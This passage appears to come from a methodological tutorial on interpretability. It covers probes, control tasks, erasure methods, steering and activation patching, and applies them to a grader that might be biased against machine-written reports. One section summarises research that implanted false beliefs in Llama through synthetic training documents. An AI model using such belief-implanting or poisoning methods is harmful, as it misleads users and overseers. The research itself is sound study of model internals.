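For machine-written text, the size of the lead over a text-only baseline also depends on which baseline is used. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's style classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.82 on MIRAGE, 13 to 24 points below their full detector. Quaremba and colleagues retrained RoBERTa as a detector, which is also a text-only baseline because it doesn't use Llama's activations. RoBERTa came close to their layer-averaged probe on unseen generators but fell well behind on unfamiliar Wikipedia writing tasks.

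Text-only baselines should be interpreted differently here than in research on leaked test questions. Braun requires that, if no questions leaked, someone who sees only the texts can't tell the two groups apart better than chance. This requirement is reasonable when the property is a fact about the model's training history, but it would make no sense for authorship, because the model also has only the text to go on. A strong text-only score therefore shows that the cues are easy to find without the model, without refuting a provenance signal.

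It can also be risky to subtract a baseline's score from the probe's and treat the remainder as the real signal. Braun tried a more elaborate correction of this kind, but his estimate of the correction varied between random splits of the data by more than the chance variation he was testing against. When he accounted for this, the p-value of his one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

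### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe shows how well it does when there is nothing to learn. Accuracy on held-out reports should fall to about 50%. If it stays higher, something is wrong with the test, such as copies of the same report in both the training and test sets. A researcher who takes several activations from each text has to shuffle the labels by text, not by activation, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did with whole sequences. On one of its tasks, the average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored nearly 100%.

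Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding test. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

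| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can also learn nearly any set of tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes. But selectivity also depends partly on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so a low control score doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is bad at memorising.

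Whole reports don't recur the way words do, so the company would need to adapt the control. It could give all reports on the same topic the same randomly chosen label. A probe that predicted these labels well on new reports could recognise topics, and might be using topic to predict source.

High selectivity does not show that a probe detects source if another property, such as quality, goes with source. A probe that responded only to quality would get 90% on the company's source labels and about 50% on shuffled ones, for a selectivity of 40 points. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property is therefore too strong when there is a confound.

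A better control shuffles the labels within each level of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict, from a point in a model's written reasoning, whether the model will recover the right answer. A probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was, so the researchers shuffled labels only among points at the same position. The real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

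The company could shuffle its source labels separately within the sound reports and the flawed reports. Nine in ten flawed reports would still be labeled "machine", so the control probe could reach 90% accuracy by responding to quality. A real probe that used only quality would also reach 90%, so its selectivity would be zero. A probe that detected source perfectly would have a selectivity of 10 points. The same method works for length if the company first sorts the reports into bands of similar length.

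One can also fit the probe to a model with the same architecture but random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on it predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Most of the second layer's accuracy therefore didn't depend on what ELMo had learned about context. If a source probe were almost as accurate on a randomly initialised copy of the company's grader, it might be relying on little more than which words the report contains. The grader could still use that information, but the probe wouldn't show that training had made the grader sensitive to authorship.

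### Is a bundle of style cues the same thing as provenance?

If an expert and a model happened to write the same report, a grader would compute the same activations for both, and no probe could tell them apart. Any provenance signal must therefore consist of traces in the text, so "it only detects style" is a weak objection to a probe. The important question is how the probe behaves when the usual traces suggest the wrong source.

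The vocabulary that Vishnyakov and Gaintseva found on the machine side suggests that their directions partly follow a formal, polished register. Some experts also write that way, and a model can write casually if prompted to. The company could test this with another 2×2 design that crosses source with register, asking experts for some reports in formal prose and some in plain prose, and prompting a model for both. If the probe's score followed the register regardless of who wrote the report, "register probe" would be a more accurate name. If machine-written reports scored higher within each register, the probe would be using other cues as well.

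The distinction makes little difference for detecting machine-written text in data that resembles the training set, because either kind of cue will work. It matters more for grading, because a grader that penalised polished prose would be unfair to experts who write formally and might be lenient towards a newer model with a plainer style.

Some traits that mark machine-written text may also be real flaws. If the model's reports tend to be vague about measurements, and experts mark human-written reports down for the same vagueness, the grader should penalise it too. Removing everything that correlates with source would then make the grader worse. The company needs to know which traits the probe responds to, and its experts have to decide which of those traits should affect the grade.

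## Why does finding the information not show that the model uses it?

Suppose the company balances its data, rules out length, topic and quality as explanations, and finds that a probe can still tell almost perfectly from its grader's activations whether a person or a machine wrote a report. The activations then contain information about the source, but the grader may not use it when marking reports.

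The probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information when it assigns marks. A report's wording is statistically related to its source, and the activations keep much of what is in the text because predicting the next word requires it. The researcher searches those activations for whatever matches the source labels, without using the grader's marks. If someone replaced the weights in every layer after the probed one with random numbers, the marks would become nonsense, but the probe would be exactly as accurate.

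### Information that was already in the text

A grader's computation runs in one direction:

source → text → activations → mark

In any chain like this, where each step depends only on the one before, processing can't add information about the source. This theorem is called the data-processing inequality. The activations contain at most as much information about the source as the text does, and the mark contains at most as much as the activations do. So when a probe finds the source in the activations, the model may only have kept information that was already in the text, without working anything out from it.

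*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under a weak assumption, a model's activations contain as much information as the original sentence. Intuitively, if no two texts produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover the text from the activations and run the best available detector on it. A powerful enough probe could therefore tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text from almost any model's activations, and its accuracy would reflect the texts rather than the model. The paper suggests instead measuring how easily a probe can extract the information.

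A linear probe is one way to measure how easily a text's source can be read from the model's activations, and a defender of probing has a good argument that a model would be unlikely to make the source easier to read if nothing used the result. On Wikipedia text, the probes that Quaremba and colleagues built were close to chance at the first layer and much better at higher layers, so the model's processing does make the source easier to read. Later layers could also pick up the signal as easily as a probe does, because they too begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

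One reason is that the model probably uses the information for another purpose. Polished paragraphs usually continue in polished prose, so tracking register helps a model predict words, and register often correlates with whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A signal that helps the model predict text could therefore play no part in how it judges a report.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, conclude from the same inequality that a property must be extractable to be used, but that being extractable is not sufficient.

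### Two graders that no probe can tell apart

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (q, s). The first measures the report's quality, and the second is +1 if a person wrote the report and −1 if a model did. Grader A gives the score q, and grader B gives q + 0.5s. A probe with weights (0, 1) returns s, so it is right every time for both graders. The difference appears only when s changes and q stays the same:

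| Grader | Probe accuracy | Score when s = −1 | Score when s = +1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | q | q | 0 |
| B | 100% | q − 0.5 | q + 0.5 | 1 |

The two graders have identical activations and differ only in what they do with them afterwards. Any probe, linear or not, therefore gives the same result for both, regardless of the amount of data.

Checking whether the probe's output correlates with the scores doesn't show whether a grader uses source, at least not on the company's original archive. If q is 1 for sound reports and −1 for flawed ones, it averages 0.8 for the human-written reports and −0.8 for the machine-written ones. Grader A ignores source, yet it scores human-written reports 1.6 points higher on average, and its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with s. Grader B's gap is 2.6 points. With equal numbers of reports in each combination of source and quality, the gaps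 shrink to 0 for Grader A and 1 for Grader B, which are the true effects of s.

A careless test could miss even grader B's bias. If the pass mark is 0, a report's source changes grader B's verdict only when q is between −0.5 and 0.5. A test set of only excellent and terrible reports would show no effect on passes and fails, even though the source had shifted every score.

### Experiments with grammar

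Much of the experimental evidence comes from grammar, where researchers can control fairly well which properties a task requires.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. In the same way, they built one set where every subject was singular and another where every object was. They also trained models on ordinary pairs, using equally many. Then they fitted probes to new sentences, half of them with each value of the property, so that chance was 50%. For a recurrent network, one of several models they tried, the probes' accuracy was:

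| Property | Ordinary pairs | Property held constant | Property held constant, no pretrained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless for the task barely changed how well a probe could read it. The last column suggests that most of the information came from the word vectors the models normally start with, which were trained earlier on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these vectors with random numbers, the probe's accuracy fell sharply. The company's grader would also start from a pretrained language model, so it could contain a signal for source before it is trained on any marks.

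A model trained only on past-tense sentences may have had no reason to discard tense, because tense never varied. An artificial task in the same paper tested irrelevant information that did vary. The model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Whether a string contained c had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models kept less of this useless information, so spare capacity, which today's language models have plenty of, may be part of the reason models keep it.

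These results show that the tasks didn't need the properties. They don't quite show that the properties had no effect, because a property can affect a model's output without helping with the task. The researchers didn't test for this by changing a property inside a trained model and watching the output. The models were also much simpler than today's, and the probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers.

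In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened on BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides and represents each token with 768 numbers. They erased a property from the final activations by removing directions until no linear probe could identify the property clearly better than guessing. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

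| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
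| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Erasing grammatical relations caused a huge drop, but the drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions and random removal did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property (p = 0.87), though with only six properties they could have detected only a very strong correlation.

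In this test BERT could see the word it was predicting, which explains the 94%. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Erasing the information about phrase starts and ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. The probes were about as accurate as before, so the same readable information made no difference to one word-prediction task and a small difference to another. For the company, evidence that the grader uses the signal in one task, such as answering who wrote a report, wouldn't settle whether it uses the signal when marking.

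Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and have no further need for them at the end. Lasri and colleagues saw something like this happen with grammatical number. They chose a task that a model can't solve without the property. In a sentence such as "The report on the pumps ___ finished", BERT has to prefer "is" to "are", so it must know that "report" is singular. They erased number either at the noun or at the hidden verb, one layer at a time, and measured the drop in accuracy:

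| Layer | Drop after erasing at the noun, in points | Drop after erasing at the hidden verb, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions at these layers lowered the score by at most 1 point. A linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly in every layer, including layers 9 to 12, where erasing it made no difference. By then the information had moved to the verb. At the verb, a probe could read number by the middle layers, yet erasing it at layer 7 or 8 was harmless, probably because the noun and the words in between could supply it again. A probe can therefore read information in a place where the model no longer uses it, or while the model has another copy elsewhere.

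In a grader that reads from left to right, the final layer's activations for the report's tokens can't affect the mark, because the model doesn't use them when it processes later tokens. A probe could identify the source from those activations with 100% accuracy, and the company would still learn nothing about what determined the mark.

### The direction that reads a signal and the direction that carries it

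Lasri and colleagues also trained a single probe on nouns and verbs together. It identified grammatical number perfectly in both, but erasing its directions at the hidden verb did little harm. Erasing the directions found by a probe trained only on hidden verbs did a lot of harm there. BERT was therefore using number at the verb, but the combined probe, despite its perfect accuracy, had found directions that mattered little there.

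A probe's weights can be misleading even in a much simpler setting. Suppose the two numbers in an activation are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is again the source and n is something unrelated, such as sentence length. Although x₂ contains no information about the source, the best probe subtracts it from x₁ to remove the noise, leaving s. Its weights are therefore (1, −1). But if the source changes and the sentence length doesn't, only x₁ changes, so the activation moves along (1, 0).

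The weights are a filter that extracts the signal, and (1, 0) is the signal's pattern, which is how it appears in the activation. Here the filter and the pattern are 45 degrees apart. If x₁ were s + 10n, the filter would be (1, −10) and the angle would be 84 degrees. In the earlier example with (q, s), the filter and the pattern were the same because, in balanced data, the other number had no noise worth subtracting.

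Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about classifiers for brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the problem in such data: the paper notes that a classifier often gives weight to places with no relevant signal, simply to cancel noise they share with other places. The correction, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* also applies, is

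a = Σₓw

where w is the filter, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and a is the pattern. Each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the probe's output. With w = (1, −1), and s equally often +1 and −1, the formula gives (1, 0), as it should. The difference in means points the same way, since n averages out. Neither method removes a confound, though.

The distinction matters when testing for use. Suppose a grader's mark is x₂, so it depends on sentence length and ignores source. Pushing the grader's activations along the probe's weights, (1, −1), lowers the mark, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that source matters. Now suppose the mark is x₁ + x₂. The same push leaves the mark unchanged because the two changes cancel, even though switching s from −1 to +1 would raise it by 2. When the mark is a weighted sum of the activations, whether the grader uses source depends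 on how much the mark changes as the activations move along the pattern.

### When a linear probe finds nothing

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. The data-processing inequality supports this for an ideal probe that can extract anything, but a linear probe can miss a signal that the model uses.

Suppose machine-written reports are all moderately formal, while human experts write either very formally or very casually. Let one number in the activation, x, be 0 for every machine-written report and either +1 or −1, equally often, for human-written ones. Then x averages 0 for both sources, so the difference in means is zero. Logistic regression gives x no weight, and ranking the reports by x gives an AUC of 0.5. But the MLP in the next layer can easily compute the absolute value of x, which identifies the source perfectly,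 and the rest of the network can use the result to lower the mark.

A model may also rely on a property at layers where probes read it poorly. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, linear probes could read its part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Yet erasing the part-of-speech information did some of the most damage to BERT's predictions around layer 3. They would have missed this if they had intervened only at the layer with the most accurate probe. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a model doesn't encode a property.

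A negative result is most informative just before the model gives its mark. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's preference for "sound" over "flawed" is a weighted sum of the values in the last token's final activation, so it is a linear probe. If source shifted this preference on average across reports of matched quality, the average activations for human-written and machine-written reports would have to differ at that point. A large enough study that found no difference there would be good evidence against an average effect, though it could miss an effect that raised some marks and lowered others equally. The company could test for an average effect more simply by comparing the marks.

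### A model that rated its training documents as synthetic

A model can also show that it recognises machine-written text when asked, yet not use that ability elsewhere. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report an example in an appendix to *Believe It or Not*. They tried to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 supporting documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Llama often adopted the claim, applied it in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

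The researchers also asked Llama, before this training, to rate how model-generated 40 of the documents looked. For most of the claims, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with an explicit warning. Training on such documents still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that Llama may not consider during training how realistic a document is, or that it may recognise synthetic documents without this having much influence on what it learns from them.

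The ratings are Llama's answers to a prompt, so they show that it could report the signal when asked. They don't show whether the signal was active without that prompt, and nobody fitted a probe to Llama's activations while it was training on the documents.

Stronger hints had little effect. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened only the most absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity. It made little or no difference to more plausible claims, although models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. A different kind of training did keep the model from adopting the claim. It used conversations in which the instructions called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers removed those instructions for the test,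 the model no longer endorsed the claim.

It makes sense that a signal for synthetic text would have little influence here. Training rewards Llama for predicting the next word of each document, and treating the document's claims as less reliable doesn't make its words easier to predict. Training pushes the company's grader much more strongly to use source, because source alone predicts nine out of ten labels in its training set.

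## How do interventions test whether the signal is used?

To test whether its grader uses a report's source, the company has to change the source signal inside the grader and see whether the marks change. It can erase the signal from the activations, steer the model by adding more of the signal, or patch in the value from another report. All three methods change some activations while the model runs but leave its weights alone, so the later layers process the altered activations as usual.

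If the grader only answers "sound" or "flawed", the company should record the log probability of "sound" minus that of "flawed", because this difference can change a lot without changing the verdict.

### Erasing the signal

Let n be a direction of length 1 along which source varies. Erasure subtracts the part of the activation that lies along n:

h′ = h − (h·n)n

After erasure, h′·n is 0 for every report, so the later layers can't get any information from the component along n. The two graders from the previous section had activations (q, s), where q is quality and s is source. Erasing n = (0, 1) turns (q, s) into (q, 0). Grader B's mark changes from q + 0.5s to q, and its gap between human-written and machine-written reports of equal quality falls from 1 to 0. Grader A's mark was already q, so it doesn't change.

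Elazar and colleagues reason that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task. That reasoning works for word prediction, but accuracy is a poor measure for a biased grader. Erasing source could lower accuracy on the company's original archive, where source predicts nine labels in ten, but it should bring the marks closer to the experts' on a balanced test set. The company should therefore look mainly at the gap in marks between human-written and machine-written reports of equal quality.

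If the gap shrinks by more than the controls can explain, the grader's marks depended on something along n at that layer, which may be the source signal or another property that shares its direction. If nothing changes, the grader can produce the same marks without that component at that layer, though source could still affect the marks in another way.

### Which directions to remove

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from every activation, then trains a new classifier on what is left. These steps repeat until the classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

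An example from the previous section shows why one round of erasure may not be enough. The activation was (s + m, m), where s is the source and m is the sentence length, and the best probe had weights (1, −1). Erasing that direction gives (m + s/2, m + s/2), which still contains half of the source signal. A second probe finds it along (1, 1), and erasing that direction leaves (0, 0), which removes the rest of the source signal but also the sentence length.

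Mean projection removes the direction of the difference in class means, instead of the direction of a probe's weights, and needs only one round. Here the difference in means points along (1, 0), so the method leaves (0, m). With more than two classes, it removes one direction per class.

LEACE, a method by Nora Belrose and colleagues, also equalises the class averages, but takes into account how the activations vary. For two classes it computes

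h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d

where d is the difference in means, μ is the average activation over all texts, and w = Σ⁻¹d, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. In the terms of the previous section, LEACE measures the signal with the filter w and subtracts it along the pattern d. In the example it leaves (m, m), so it removes the source and nothing else.

Measuring from the average μ also changes the activations much less than plain erasure does. Suppose human-written reports average 10 along n and machine-written ones average 12. Plain erasure sets every projection to 0, a value the later layers may never normally receive, and that alone could change the marks. Measuring from μ sets every projection to 11 instead, which removes the same information.

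Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the three methods on BERT. They repeated Elazar and colleagues' tests for three grammatical properties. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any erasure. Its accuracy afterwards was:

| Property | Method | Directions removed | After erasing the property | After removing as many random directions |
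|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | Nullspace projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | Nullspace projection | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
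| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

BERT's activations have only 768 numbers, so nullspace projection for the first two properties removed nearly everything in them. Random removal did even more damage, so the test provides no evidence that BERT used either property. Elazar and colleagues had found a clear effect for the 45 parts of speech in a run that removed 585 directions. The number of rounds depends partly on chance, which here was enough to reverse the conclusion.

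Mean projection and LEACE give much clearer evidence that BERT used these properties, but the size of the accuracy drop still depends on the method. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, although probes recovered the property equally badly after either method (14.3% of the time, against 11.4% for guessing). LEACE changed the activations less overall, so part of the larger drop with mean projection may come from damage to other information. A drop in accuracy is therefore a rough guide to how much a model relies on a property.

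Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also ran a check that Elazar and colleagues had introduced. They restored the erased information by attaching the correct label to each altered activation, then retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to almost 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, but to only 87% for grammatical relations after nullspace projection, so the missing label couldn't account for all of that damage. This check would be misleading on the company's archive, because a retrained grader could get 90% of the labels right from the source label alone, whether or not it had used source before retraining.

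These results come from a single run with one small model. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with it because it's simpler, then adding LEACE if the checks raise doubts. For a property with two classes, such as source, both methods remove a single direction.

### Erasing quality by mistake

Even the best of these methods removes whatever goes with the label, including a confound. Suppose a grader reads only quality. Its mark is u·h with u = (1, 0), so it ignores the second number in the activation, which carries source. The company's estimate of the source direction is slightly off and points along n = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (1, 0), h·n = 0.6, and erasure gives

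(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The mark falls from 1 to 0.64, even though the grader never used the source signal, because the edit meant to remove that signal removed 36% of the quality signal.

The original archive would produce a similar estimate, because source and quality are correlated there. Here q is 1 for sound reports and −1 for flawed ones, and s is 1 for human-written reports and −1 for machine-written ones. The difference in means, scaled to length 1, is (0.62, 0.78).

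After the company erases (0.6, 0.8), the grader's mark is 0.64q − 0.48s:

| Report | Mark before | Mark after |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, sound | 1 | 0.16 |
| Machine-written, sound | 1 | 1.12 |
| Human-written, flawed | −1 | −1.12 |
| Machine-written, flawed | −1 | −0.16 |

The edit created a bias that the grader didn't have. With equal numbers of reports in each cell, human-written and machine-written reports had the same average score before the edit, but machine-written reports scored 0.96 points higher afterwards. On the original archive, human-written reports scored 1.6 points higher on average before the edit because most of them are sound. The edit reduced that gap to 0.06, so the company might wrongly conclude that it had found and removed a bias.

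The solution is again to use balanced data, both to estimate the direction and to test the edit. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, faced a similar problem with a direction for truth in Llama 2 models. In their statements about which country a city is in, true statements tended to be more probable. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 in the 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "not" to the statements, the correlation became −0.63. A direction fitted to both sets together is less likely to track how probable the text is instead of whether it is true.

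The company could also remove from n any part along its estimate of the quality direction. In the example this leaves (0, 1), and erasing that doesn't change the marks. But if the grader marks reports down partly because it treats machine-like phrasing as a sign of poor quality, the test would then miss some of the influence the company wants to find.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

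h′ = h + αv

The researcher chooses the direction v, the layer, the tokens and the dose α. The dose is easiest to interpret if v has length 1. If human-written reports average 10 along v and machine-written ones average 12, a dose of 2 gives a typical human-written report the value of a typical machine-written one. The layer and tokens matter because the change can affect the mark only through later computation. For example, adding v to the report's own tokens in the last layer couldn't change the mark.

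If the mark is a weighted sum u·h of the steered activation, adding αv to the activation changes the mark by αu·v, the same amount for every report. A positive result shows that moving the activation along v can change the mark. With the mistaken direction from the last example, a dose of 1 would raise the mark by 0.6, again without the grader reading source. A null result shows that the mark isn't sensitive to that direction at the tested layers, tokens and doses.

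Erasure removes the signal and checks whether the marks change, so it tests whether the grader needs the signal. Steering tests whether changing the signal can change the marks, which is a weaker condition. Suppose a grader deducts points only when the signal s falls below −2, but s is always +1 or −1 for real reports. Steering a human-written report from +1 to −1 doesn't change its mark, and neither does erasing s, but steering it to −4 lowers the mark. Steering far enough could therefore make this grader look biased, even though its marks don't depend on source in ordinary use.

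Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, tried both methods on one direction and got very different results. They fitted 55 linear probes to the outputs of the attention layers in Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different kind of harmful request, such as employment scams, and then found the main direction of the 55 weight vectors. A safety classifier rated 89% of the unaltered model's replies to 100 harmful prompts as safe. Erasing the direction at five layers raised this to 91%. Steering away from harm along the same direction raised it to as much as 100%, with a small loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

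The steering result alone doesn't establish that the model normally relies on this direction when it decides what to answer, because steering may have used the direction in a way that ordinary prompts don't. The erasure result alone doesn't rule out such reliance, because erasure may have left other copies of the information, and with 89% of replies already safe, there was little room for improvement.

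The dose can also push activations into regions that no real text produces. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3 70B between joy and anger. They used the scaled weights of a logistic regression probe and added them, with α = 1, to every token at three of the 80 layers while the model wrote. The prompt was only "Write one sentence", so that any emotion would come from the steering. Three raters who didn't know the conditions scored 80 sentences from 1 to 10 for emotional tone and for coherence:

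| Steered towards | Emotional tone (10 = very positive) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The sentences steered towards anger were mostly garbled, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. Choi and Weber suggest that steering may have moved the activations into regions the model had never encountered. Steering through a neutral emotion first didn't make the sentences more coherent.

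The difference in tone is too large and too specific to be an accident, so these directions can affect what the model writes. Choi and Weber also conclude that the directions are actively involved in how the model generates emotion. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't compare the directions with random ones or try erasing them. They also tested only one steering strength, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker one would have made the sentences angry and kept them readable.

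To avoid this problem, the company should keep doses within the range that real reports cover and check that the steered activations still resemble natural ones. Shah and colleagues rescaled each steered activation to its original length. This prevents abnormal lengths, but a rescaled activation can still point in an unusual direction.

### Equally accurate directions can have different effects

To steer a model, a researcher has to choose a direction, either a probe's weights or the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark compared the two on true and false statements. Both classified statements about equally accurately, including types of statement they weren't trained on, but the difference-in-means directions had more influence on whether the model treated a statement as true.

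Their explanation rests on the earlier distinction between a filter and a pattern. If another feature, such as the topic, lies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted weights are good for reading truth but no longer point in the direction the activation moves when truth changes.

Suppose the activation is (s + m, m) and the mark equals its first number. A push of length 1 along the difference in means, (1, 0), raises the mark by 1. A push of the same length along the probe's weights, (1, −1), raises it by 0.71. If sentence length had ten times as much effect on the first number and the same effect on the second, the activation would be (s + 10m, m), the probe's weights would be (1, −10), and a push of length 1 along them would raise the mark by only 0.10. A researcher who steered with those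 weights could easily miss an effect of source.

The company can use the two vectors for different purposes. Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference in means by Σ⁻¹ when they classify statements similar to the training data, and use the plain difference as the feature's direction. But the plain difference is still vulnerable to confounds, as the quality example showed. Two directions can also have equal accuracy because one tracks source and the other tracks something that always accompanies source in the test data. Comparing their effects on the marks might then distinguish them.

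### Patching

Patching replaces an activation with one the model produced on another text. The researcher runs the model on text A and saves an activation, then runs it on text B with the saved activation in place of B's own. If the output for B moves towards the output for A, the saved activation carried information that affects the output.

Marks and Tegmark used this to find where Llama 2 13B processes the truth of a statement. They gave it two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for the label. They saved the activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and inserted them into the Chicago run one token and one layer at a time. Three groups of activations shifted the answer towards "TRUE": those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end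 of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The second group seemed most likely to hold a summary of whether the statement was true.

The natural texts for testing a grader are matched pairs, each with a human-written and a machine-written version of the same report. The versions will differ in length, so their tokens won't line up, but the company can patch at the tokens after the report, which are the same in both prompts. Replacing the whole activation would transfer everything that differs between the versions, including any flaw the rewriting introduced or repaired. At the last token in the last layer, it would give one version the other's mark, and this would happen with any grader.

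The company can instead transfer only the source component. With a direction v of length 1, and p_A and p_B the projections of the two activations onto it, the patched activation is

h′_B = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Patching is steering by an amount set by a real pair of texts. In grader B, suppose the machine-written version of a text has activation (q, −1) and the human-written version has activation (q, 1). Patching the human-written version along (0, 1) changes its activation to (q, −1) and lowers its mark by 1, which is the whole difference between the two versions' marks.

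Researchers often report the share of the difference that a patch recovers, which is B's change in mark divided by the original difference between A's and B's marks. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio can become very large, or negative, when the original difference is close to zero. A grader that ignores source would give A and B nearly equal marks, so the company should also report the changes in marks.

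If patching a component shifts the mark as predicted across many pairs, the component contains information that can change the mark at strengths that occur naturally. This is stronger evidence than steering at an arbitrary strength. But it doesn't prove that the model normally uses the component, because patching along a single direction can create an effect that doesn't occur when the model runs without the patch.

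### How a patch can create its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this illusion arises. It needs two perpendicular directions. The first differs between the two texts, but nothing later in the model reads it. They call this direction disconnected. The second can change the output, but has the same value for both texts, so they call it dormant. The illusory direction combines them:

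v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The disconnected part makes the projections of A and B differ. The patch then moves B along all of v, including the dormant part, which changes the output.

Suppose the activation has three numbers, (q, s, r), and the mark is q + r, so s has no effect on it. In every real report, r is 0. Two matched reports then have activations (q, −1, 0) for the machine-written version and (q, 1, 0) for the human-written one, and both get the mark q. Replacing the human-written version's component along (0, 1, 1)/√2 with the machine-written version's changes its activation to (q, 0, −1). Its mark falls by 1, as if the grader penalised machine-written text, but only because the patch gave r a value it never has in real reports.

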